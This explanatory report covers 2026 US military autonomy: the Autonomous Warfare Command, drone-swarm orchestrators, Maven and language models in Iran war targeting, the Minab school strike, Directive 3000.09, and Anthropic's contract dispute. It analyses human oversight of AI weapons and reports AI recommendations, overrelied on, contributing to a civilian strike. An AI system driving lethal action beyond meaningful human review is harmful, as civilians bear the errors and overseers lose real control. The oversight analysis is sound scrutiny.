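In July 2026, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered a single manager to oversee uncrewed systems. On September 30, Hegseth went much further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, and would give drones a four-star headquarters like those that direct American forces in the Pacific or the Middle East.

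Hegseth assigned a team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that a November 30 memo gave the team until the end of December to consult Congress on the command's powers, until January 7 to send the president a nominee for commander, and until October 1, 2027, to have the command ready to begin operating.

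Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command. West and Strasiser wrote that without such a law, the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already had. That might be enough to get started, but a later secretary could take those powers back. Work's panels and Hicks's steering group likewise depended on the officials who founded them.

The command's approved mission, also set out in the memo, is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the armed forces and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and to provide "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost, or using the drone to destroy something much more valuable. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS gave Task & Purpose the example of drones worth $100,000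 destroying radars worth millions in the Middle East.

Work's phrase in 2015 was "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". In his account, a person was half of the weapon and the main reason to expect it to win. The new mission statement does not mention human decisions and attributes the advantage to cost, quantity and speed of production. This is good evidence of what the department now thinks it lacks, but a mission statement does not set rules on the use of force, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons applies to the command whether or not the mission repeats it.

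Hegseth's choice of name suggests the opposite. He said that at Agincourt in 1415 an outnumbered English army beat French knights with a new technology, the longbow. But English archers needed years of practice to draw those bows, which made them an expensive and carefully trained force, so the battle supports Work's argument at least as well as it supports an argument for cheap weapons.

### Plain English for a fleet

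An American drone usually needs at least one trained operator, who directs it constantly by remote control for all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense. A force that works this way would need thousands of operators to use thousands of drones at once. In January 2026 DIU, DAWG and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that would let one person direct a group of different vehicles.

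The software would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touched instructions into commands for each machine, according to DIU (2026). Companies would take increasingly difficult tests over about six months, and any that failed one would drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led DAWG, wanted people to give orders in plain language that stated "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" rather than click through menus.

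Suppose a Marine officer has 50 armed drones and gives this order: "Watch the channel until dawn. Sink any landing craft heading for the beach, but stay away from the harbor. Keep ten drones in reserve."

| Part of the order | What the officer has decided | What the software must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the channel until dawn | The area and the time limit | Which drones fly, and when each returns to recharge |
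| Sink any landing craft | The kind of target | Whether a particular boat is a landing craft or a ferry |
| Heading for the beach | The condition for an attack | Which courses and speeds count |
| Stay away from the harbor | A limit on the attack | How wide a margin to leave |
| Keep ten in reserve | How much force to commit | Which ten |

The officer has made the decisions that commanders usually make, and the software makes those they usually leave to subordinates. The difficult one to delegate is whether a particular boat counts as a target. A lieutenant who sees an odd-looking boat can consider whether the captain would want to sink it. The software will apply its criteria for "landing craft", and the officer may not discover what they are until an engagement depends on them.

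A small change in an order's wording can also change how the weapon is classified. An order to sink six boats marked on a screen would make the drones semi-autonomous, but an order to sink "any landing craft", like Work's list of ship types, would make them autonomous weapons, which would normally need senior review. If the drones were approved only for the first kind of order, an orchestrator that accepts plain English would have to detect the difference and reject the second.

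DIU's announcement left open whether the winning software would pass on orders to attack, and who would have to approve each order. Donovan said only that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. That standard is demanding, because a list of 50 positions on a map would show the officer what the drones are doing but little about why.

### Fifty drones and twenty seconds

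One safeguard is to have the officer approve every attack. Suppose each of the 50 drones finds a target at about the same time, and the officer needs 20 seconds to look at each picture and decide. Reviewing all 50 would take 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes.

| Drones asking at once | One operator, 20 seconds each | One operator, 5 seconds each | Operators needed to finish in a minute, at 20 seconds each |
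|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 |
| 50 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 17 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes | 334 |

In 17 minutes a truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour covers nearly 17 kilometers, so the last pictures in the queue would be useless by the time the officer reached them. Small drones might also run low on power while they waited. Cutting the review time to five seconds per picture shortens the queue to about four minutes, but gives the officer little chance to notice anything wrong.

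With 334 operators, the military could approve 1,000 attacks in a minute. The table therefore doesn't support the Defense One opinion article's conclusion that keeping a person in the loop becomes "a mathematical impossibility" when thousands of systems operate together. Employing that many operators is expensive, and an enemy could jam the links they rely on, but the military could choose to do it.

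The officer's workload also depends heavily on how often the drones find targets. If each of the 50 drones finds one every half hour, the officer gets 100 requests an hour and spends 33 minutes on approvals, which is manageable. If each finds one every ten minutes, the officer gets 300 requests an hour, which take 100 minutes to review. One person can therefore approve every shot during a patrol but not during a mass attack, which is what Replicator's drones were intended for.

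Putting the officer on the loop has limited benefit. An officer who glances at each of 50 drones for two seconds needs 100 seconds to check them all. A drone that starts its final dive just after the officer looks away could hit the wrong boat before the officer checks it again.

Senator Jack Reed raised this problem at the March 2026 hearing, warning that large numbers of autonomous systems increase the chance of miscalculation. Metz, who had 28 seconds to answer, said that operators "are on the loop on this 100 percent of the time" and that lawyers check every step against the law of war. Taken literally, "on the loop" means only that someone can stop an attack. Metz may have been speaking loosely, since pilots still fly most such drones by hand. But the program's second round of tests was meant to reward drones that don't need constant piloting, so the wording will matter more as the drones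 improve.

### Approving the mission

Alternatively, the officer could approve the mission once and let the drones carry it out. T.S. Allen defended a similar approach at Brookings. He expected AI to take over tasks such as steering a drone into a tank's tracks, which its armor doesn't protect. He said the decision to send a drone after a tank "will become more important" even as machines take over the attack itself.

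There is a good case that this is still human control. Commanders have always given orders that other people carry out in detail, and they remain responsible for those orders. One human decision already releases all 40 submunitions in a CBU-105.

Approving a mission may even allow better judgment than reviewing pictures one at a time. The officer in the example had 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Reviewing 50 pictures in that time leaves 20 seconds for each, under stress and with the software's suggestion already on the screen. If the officer reviews a single order instead, the same time is enough to check where the ferries run, ask what the software has mistaken for a landing craft in the past, and enlarge the no-fire zone around the harbor.

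How well this works depends on how much can change between the order and the attack. Little is likely to change if the order covers one channel for ten minutes. If it lasts until dawn, a fishing fleet may sail into the channel, or the enemy may start evacuating civilians in landing craft. When enough can change, the officer is choosing only the conditions for attacks, not the attacks themselves, and is guessing about a situation nobody has seen yet.

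Separate approvals also give an officer the chance to stop a mistake from being repeated, which careful planning can't replace. If all 50 drones run the same software, they will probably make the same mistake. An officer who reviews attacks one at a time may notice that something is wrong after a second ferry is attacked, and stop the remaining attacks. After a single approval, all 50 drones could attack before anyone notices.

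A compromise would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The officer could approve the mission, check each of the first few attacks, and then review only the targets the software identifies with low confidence. If that were one target in ten, the queue for 50 drones would fall to five pictures, or 100 seconds. The officer would still miss mistakes the software made with high confidence. Tight restrictions on area and time, and a working link to recall the drones, would limit the damage.

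Berger thought the military should look beyond the robot wingman. He called pairing crewed and uncrewed systems "a step towards something else", in which groups of machines in the air, on the water and underwater would work with one another, often with poor communications. He asked where the person fits into such a group but did not claim to know. Kumar expected that deciding where human judgment belongs would take longer than solving the technical problems.

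By December 2026 the Pentagon was paying companies to let software divide tasks among drones and coordinate their movements, but it had not announced any general permission for swarms to choose their own targets. Officials still promised that a person would be responsible for the use of force, though their descriptions of that person ranged from an operator who watches each drone to a commander who sends them out. The pressure to settle on the commander came mainly from the number of drones, since one person cannot watch 50 of them carefully at once, even if they are all slow.

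## Project Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

A long list of targets can give a headquarters too many decisions at once, just as a large swarm can for its operator. The United States had such a list when it went to war with Iran in 2026. Much of the software behind the list came from Project Maven, the most direct descendant of the Third Offset to be used in combat on a large scale.

### From drone video to target lists

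When Work founded Project Maven in April 2017, American drones over the Middle East were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the project used computer vision to search the footage for places where militants might be hiding. Analysts then reviewed what the software marked. This was human-machine collaboration as Work had described it, and it covered only the first steps of the kill chain. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested.

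Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the successor, Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the system identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target, then drafts a course of action that covers the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders once had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Now they can go from finding a target to ordering a strike by clicking on one screen, which reduces hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

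In late 2024, Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven. Klare writes that officers could then ask for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Software therefore had a part in most of the kill chain, from finding targets to assessing damage, but a person still approved each strike. Anthropic later lost its military work in a dispute with the Pentagon.

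Robert Work left his successors to decide whether to fund the Third Offset's projects, and Project Maven was one they funded. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, who now holds Work's old job, made Maven a program of record, which brings it stable funding. By then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### What Maven could do before the war

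The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the most quoted result, a team of 20 using the software could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a study from a Georgetown University research center. The comparison is loose, because an exercise is simpler than an invasion and two decades of better networks would have saved some staff without any AI. But these factors can hardly explain a hundredfold difference.

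Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), a Bloomberg feature about the same corps, reports that one targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. It also reports that the corps's human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

At that point the person was still better than the machine at recognizing tanks, which is when human-machine teams tend to do best. But the officer was working almost three times as fast, which left less time to notice the machine's mistakes. The software has surely improved since 2024. None of these figures measures how many of the approved targets were wrong, which is a more serious gap than their age.

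### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by March 5, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

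Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports of a higher figure of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of which came from Grok, a language model made by Elon Musk's xAI. The 5,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Central Command's count of just over 2,000 after almost a week, unless the higher figure includes Israeli strikes or counts several aim points at one site separately.

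Accounts of the AI's role also differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be true if Claude suggests targets by ranking places that people have already entered in a military database.

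A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but a team would have only that long for each target if it approved them all by itself, in sequence. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have 50 targets each, or about 29 minutes per target. A high daily total is therefore not proof that nobody could have checked the targets, though critics often treat it as such.

| Targets to approve | One team | 5 teams | 20 teams | 100 teams |
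|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 a day, the average over 38 days | 4 minutes | 21 minutes | 84 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 a day, as on the first day | 86 seconds | 7 minutes | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour, a goal that Woodcock and Dorsey cite | 3.6 seconds | 18 seconds | 72 seconds | 6 minutes |

These figures probably understate the time available to review each first-day target, because staff could review those targets before the day of the strikes. Officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If 20 teams had worked 12 hours a day for the three weeks before the war, they could have spent five hours on each of 1,000 targets. The later days of the campaign are a harder test of human review, because by then the system was turning damage reports into new target lists within minutes.

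However, adding teams saves time only at the steps they work on. If 20 teams of analysts prepare targets but one lawyer on duty has to clear them all, the lawyer still has only 86 seconds for each, as does a general who personally approves every strike. Cutting staff also reduces the time available per target. If the 20 people in the Army's team worked in two shifts of ten, each checking targets alone, they would have about 14 minutes per target. Central Command certainly had more people than that, but it has not published how many reviewed targets or how they divided the work.

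### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, and wounded at least 95, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties. Other death counts exceed 170.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security reports that video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door on the same day, that experts matched fragments to a Tomahawk, and that no other country in the war is known to have the weapon. A preliminary military inquiry also found American forces likely responsible. Publicly, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, which belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

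The school building used to be inside the base. A wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, as described in Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

What went wrong inside the American military is less certain, because almost everything known about it comes from anonymous officials. Their best-supported claim is that the intelligence was old. People familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that officials thought the building was an arms depot, and The New York Times reported the same day that the preliminary inquiry blamed outdated data. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database, said in a Sky documentary that outdated target data was a general problem. According to the analyst, whose account Woodcock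 and Dorsey summarize, the agency was supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years but took far longer, and its leaders considered that acceptable.

Reports give two accounts of what happened to warnings before the strike. According to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems did not exchange data. CNN's three sources said the software for developing targets contained alerts telling staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts may be true, but several outlets have confirmed only the claim about old intelligence, not the claim that officials ignored alerts.

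Maven's role is the most disputed point. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed ordinary human failure. Semafor's sources agreed. In a Bloomberg investigation six months later, however, officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's AI (Torpey, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

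These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the database listed the school as an arms depot, Maven could rank it as an important target and propose two Tomahawks without any software error, and Palantir's denial would be accurate. An officer reviewing the recommendation would also see an arms depot, because the screen uses the same database entry. If the officer took the recommendation as a sign that somebody had checked the building, that would be overreliance on AI, even though the original error was human.

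More time alone would not have saved the school in this example, because an officer with 29 minutes, or five hours, could still have approved the strike if everything on the screen came from the old entry. Catching the mistake required outside information. For example, comparing recent satellite images with older ones would have shown the new walls and a separate entrance. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

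An error like this can also happen without AI. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because targeting databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that the faulty intelligence at Minab may have had nothing to do with AI. But they argue that software turns bad entries into strikes faster and in greater numbers, and removes delays in which somebody might have had doubts.

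The weeks before the war offer some support for that view. Staff added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets, leaving reviewers with more material than they could handle, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Newswav. Without software to process that material, Central Command might have prepared a shorter list. The school could still have been on it, since it was recorded as part of a naval base. The same kind of software could also have prevented the strike by checking thousands of buildings for new walls and playgrounds, a tedious image-analysis task much like Project Maven's earliest work.

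### An inquiry without a report

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. Central Command then held on to it, according to lawmakers quoted in a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent. In early July, a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters).

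The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A United Nations mission had found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If officers ignored alerts about old intelligence, it would be hard to argue that they met that standard, whatever the software recommended.

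Palantir appears to have noticed the political risk. By November it was presenting itself as concerned with protecting civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the challenge the company faced in a divided Washington.

### Was the approval real?

The official position is that people decided on every strike. Secretary Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to CNN. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran and that AI changed how it worked.

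No public evidence contradicts the narrow claim that a person approved each strike, but there is dispute over how much that approval involved. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told The National that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply trusted the machine. Experiments on automation bias make this fear reasonable, but they can't show what happened in a particular headquarters.

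Several facts would help to settle it:

1. How many people reviewed targets at each step, and how many minutes did they spend on each? An average for the whole staff would hide a rushed lawyer or commander.
2. Could they see when somebody last checked the entry, and did they have a source that did not depend on it?
3. How often did they reject a recommendation, and how many bad ones did they miss? The Pentagon could estimate the misses by having a second group recheck a random sample.
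4. What happened to officers who delayed a strike? Permission to say no is worth little if it damages a career.

Congress apparently does not know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he lacked the detail to know, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that" (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*).

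Witnesses at a September 16 hearing in Washington warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning only partly applies to Minab, because extra time alone would not have corrected an outdated entry.

A House bill from July comes closer to addressing the problem. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the old database was not AI, so checking against it could have satisfied this requirement. To protect the school, the rule would also have had to require recent evidence, such as a satellite image from the past month.

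Another proposal would change how the software presents its advice. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek 2026) describes a design by Eli Talbert in which the software hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. The analyst must also write a sentence explaining the choice, and a different person authorizes the attack. These steps should reduce automation bias without adding much time. The design would work best for questions that an analyst can answer from the evidence on the screen, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, and less well when that evidence is out of date.

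### A new targeting doctrine

On June 25, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all the armed services choose and attack targets. Officials approved the new version in April but did not publish it. Under the existing rules, a person initiates each action. In the new version, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (quoted in Wondrasek).

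That sounds like a move from in the loop to on the loop, and Wondrasek reads it that way, but the phrase alone doesn't establish this because "action" can cover so much. Software initiates an action when it sends a drone back for a second look at a truck, which few people would object to, but also when it launches a missile at the truck. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, describes the change more cautiously, as letting AI start certain steps under a person's supervision.

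A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, but that describes the tools in use, and the disputed phrase is about future ones. The doctrine also reportedly includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Officials in Bloomberg's later investigation said something close to that had happened at Minab.

The doctrine was reportedly intended to increase the tempo of operations. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's report, says the document adds that the speed of future war and rivals' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless, so its wording should be treated with caution. But Kendall and others had publicly made the same argument about relative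 tempo for years.

Some officers still believed in Work's original contrast. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Schogol of Task & Purpose in June that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were trying to replace people with AI, whereas the United States was not. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. The comparison is less reassuring after Minab, where the American system destroyed a school even though a person was in charge.

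Speed was also the main argument for using Maven in Iran. Cooper said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That is a good reason to hurry when the target is a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in ten minutes, but a poor one when the target is a building. Commanders may have wanted to hit the naval base on the first day, before its crews could leave, but they had years beforehand to check what stood beside it.

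In this war the Pentagon delegated to software much of the work of finding and ranking targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage. The Pentagon says people still decided whether to attack, but the public record does not show how much time or independent information they had to make that decision. The main reason for delegating more was the pursuit of a faster tempo, and it was practical because the software let a small staff handle a very long target list. The unpublished doctrine may extend this delegation, depending on which actions the Pentagon lets AI initiate.

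## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, from 2012 to the rewrite ordered in 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, is public, unlike its 2026 targeting doctrine. Ashton Carter, later Robert Work's boss, signed the original, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012, before the Third Offset began. Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026, a few months after his administration fell out with an AI company over autonomous weapons.

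### What the directive requires

Under the directive, a weapon's design must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, as CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

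A commander's decision to launch can count as that judgment. But some of the Department of Defense's other requirements are more specific, and they apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well:

- The weapon must finish its attack within the area and time that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before going on. A drone sent to search one valley for 20 minutes may not try the next valley because the first was empty.
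- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off.
- Lawyers must check that the weapon complies with the law of war.

The limit on area and time probably does the most to keep a commander's decision meaningful, because less can change in 20 minutes than in a night. But the directive sets no maximum. A commander who intends a weapon to search a whole province for a week satisfies this clause if the weapon stays in the province and stops after a week.

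The department also accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking anything.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Officials running a weapons program can use a flow chart in the directive to find out whether theirs is one of them. In plain words, it works like this:

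1. Is the weapon intended to be used only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or does an earlier approval already cover it? If so, it needs no senior review.
2. Does it defend a base or vehicle with people in it against attacks that are very fast or very numerous? It is exempt if an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment.
3. Does it defend drones or uncrewed boats? It is exempt on the same two conditions.
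4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as a radar jammer does? If so, it is exempt.
5. If the answer to every question is no, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops get it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
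| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures and hacking | The design addresses them | Safeguards work, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished their review |

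The department may not develop or field the weapon without the officials' approval. Early research needs no approval, because formal development begins only after the technology has matured. A company can therefore build and fly a prototype that chooses its own targets before any of these officials has considered it.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. A waiver could remove the requirement for three senior officials to agree, but a separate clause would still require a legal review whenever the department buys or modifies such a weapon. The need is most likely to seem urgent in a war, when mistakes would kill people.

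### What changed in 2023

By Breaking Defense's count, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added the flow chart, a set of ethical principles for AI, and a working group to help program officials determine whether they need a review and prepare for one. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, and his annotated copy of the new text, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), presented the revision as the first major update since 2012. Both descriptions are fair, since the procedure became much clearer while the limits on weapons hardly changed.

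The revision was meant mainly to correct misunderstandings. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups outside the Pentagon seemed to imagine killer robots stockpiled in its basement, while many people inside it thought autonomous weapons were forbidden. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing them. Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the revision seemed designed to make deployment easier. These accounts are compatible, because program managers are more likely to build autonomous weapons once they know they are allowed to.

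One change in 2023 did loosen a limit, by adding an exemption for defending drones and uncrewed boats. It extends Work's exception for crews under missile attack to vehicles with nobody aboard, where a slow response endangers only equipment. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed ships, the new one doesn't require the attack to be fast or large. A gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore select which approaching boats to fire on, with an operator watching, even if the operator had plenty of time to choose.

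### A gun that is exempt and a drone that isn't

Suppose the Army wants a gun to protect a supply base from swarms of small drones. The radar detects thirty drones 3 kilometers away, approaching at 50 meters per second. They will arrive in 60 seconds, so the gun has 2 seconds for each drone. Once an operator switches it on, the gun selects which drones to shoot and in what order. The operator can stop it at any time.

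The gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review because it fires only at equipment and defends a staffed base against a saturation attack. The program office must record the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding. The gun still goes through the usual testing and legal review.

Now suppose the drones are coming from a truck 2 kilometers away, and the base commander wants the gun to find and destroy such trucks by itself. The directive forbids this without senior approval because, although a truck is equipment, shooting it does not intercept a drone. Letting the gun target soldiers approaching the fence by itself also requires senior approval, because soldiers are not equipment. The directive does not forbid an operator to aim the gun at the truck, because a person would then have selected the target.

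The exemption is less protective than it may sound because "equipment" includes aircraft with pilots in them. A supervised air defense system that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile has still fired at a permitted kind of target.

The second hypothetical weapon is a drone that hunts mobile missile launchers. A commander sends it to an area of 400 square kilometers, where it searches for up to 40 minutes and dives on the first launcher of a certain type that it finds. It has no radio link for an enemy to jam.

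This drone isn't semi-autonomous, because a type of launcher doesn't count as a specific group of targets. It also has no operator supervising it, attacks rather than defends, and kills, so it needs both reviews.

Before development, the three officials would ask how a commander can exercise judgment over a drone that nobody can call back. The developers might answer that the commander chooses an area where few civilian trucks resemble launchers, sets the timer, and sees test results for similar terrain. Before fielding, the officials would want evidence that commanders could do this in exercises and that the drone could cope with decoys.

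An approved weapon can need approval again. Teaching the drone to attack radar trucks, for example, would change its set of targets, and both reviews would start over if the change was substantial enough to fall outside what the officials had approved. The same rule covers substantial changes to the drone's algorithms. That could be a problem for weapons built on commercial AI, because Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy calls for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of release. Two senior reviews a month are hardly practical, so the program's managers would have to keep the old model or decide that each update was minor, which they have room to do because the directive does not define "substantially".

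A small difference in software can also determine whether the drone needs the reviews. If it could attack only launchers that an operator had marked on a map, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Adding a second mode designed to hunt for launchers without an operator marking them would require the reviews, even if no crew ever used that mode.

Nobody outside the government can check how officials answer these questions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process or would have to.

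### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's use of its language model, Claude, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department told the company to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, relying mostly on facts that neither side disputes.

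Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He told the Pentagon that the company's limits came from knowing how the models fail and that he was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values. Improved models could resolve the concern about reliability but might not resolve the objection based on values, so the Pentagon had some reason to wonder whether better test results would ever change the company's position.

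Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) later made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that the military faces operational uncertainty if the maker of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

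"Veto" overstates what Anthropic could do. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the Pentagon was using it. The concern about dependence is more convincing, because losing a supplier is disruptive once the military has built its model into many systems. Even after deciding to stop using Claude, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months.

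The word "lawful" matters because Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not an act of Congress, and the department can waive or rewrite it. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" is therefore relying on a safeguard that its customer controls. The senior review, however, is supposed to test whether a weapon works reliably under realistic conditions, which was Amodei's concern. A contract that allowed autonomous weapons only after both reviews under the 2023 rules might have met much of his technical objection, but it would not have satisfied Hegseth, who wanted no limits beyond the law.

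Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline and a day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3.

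### Two courts, two answers

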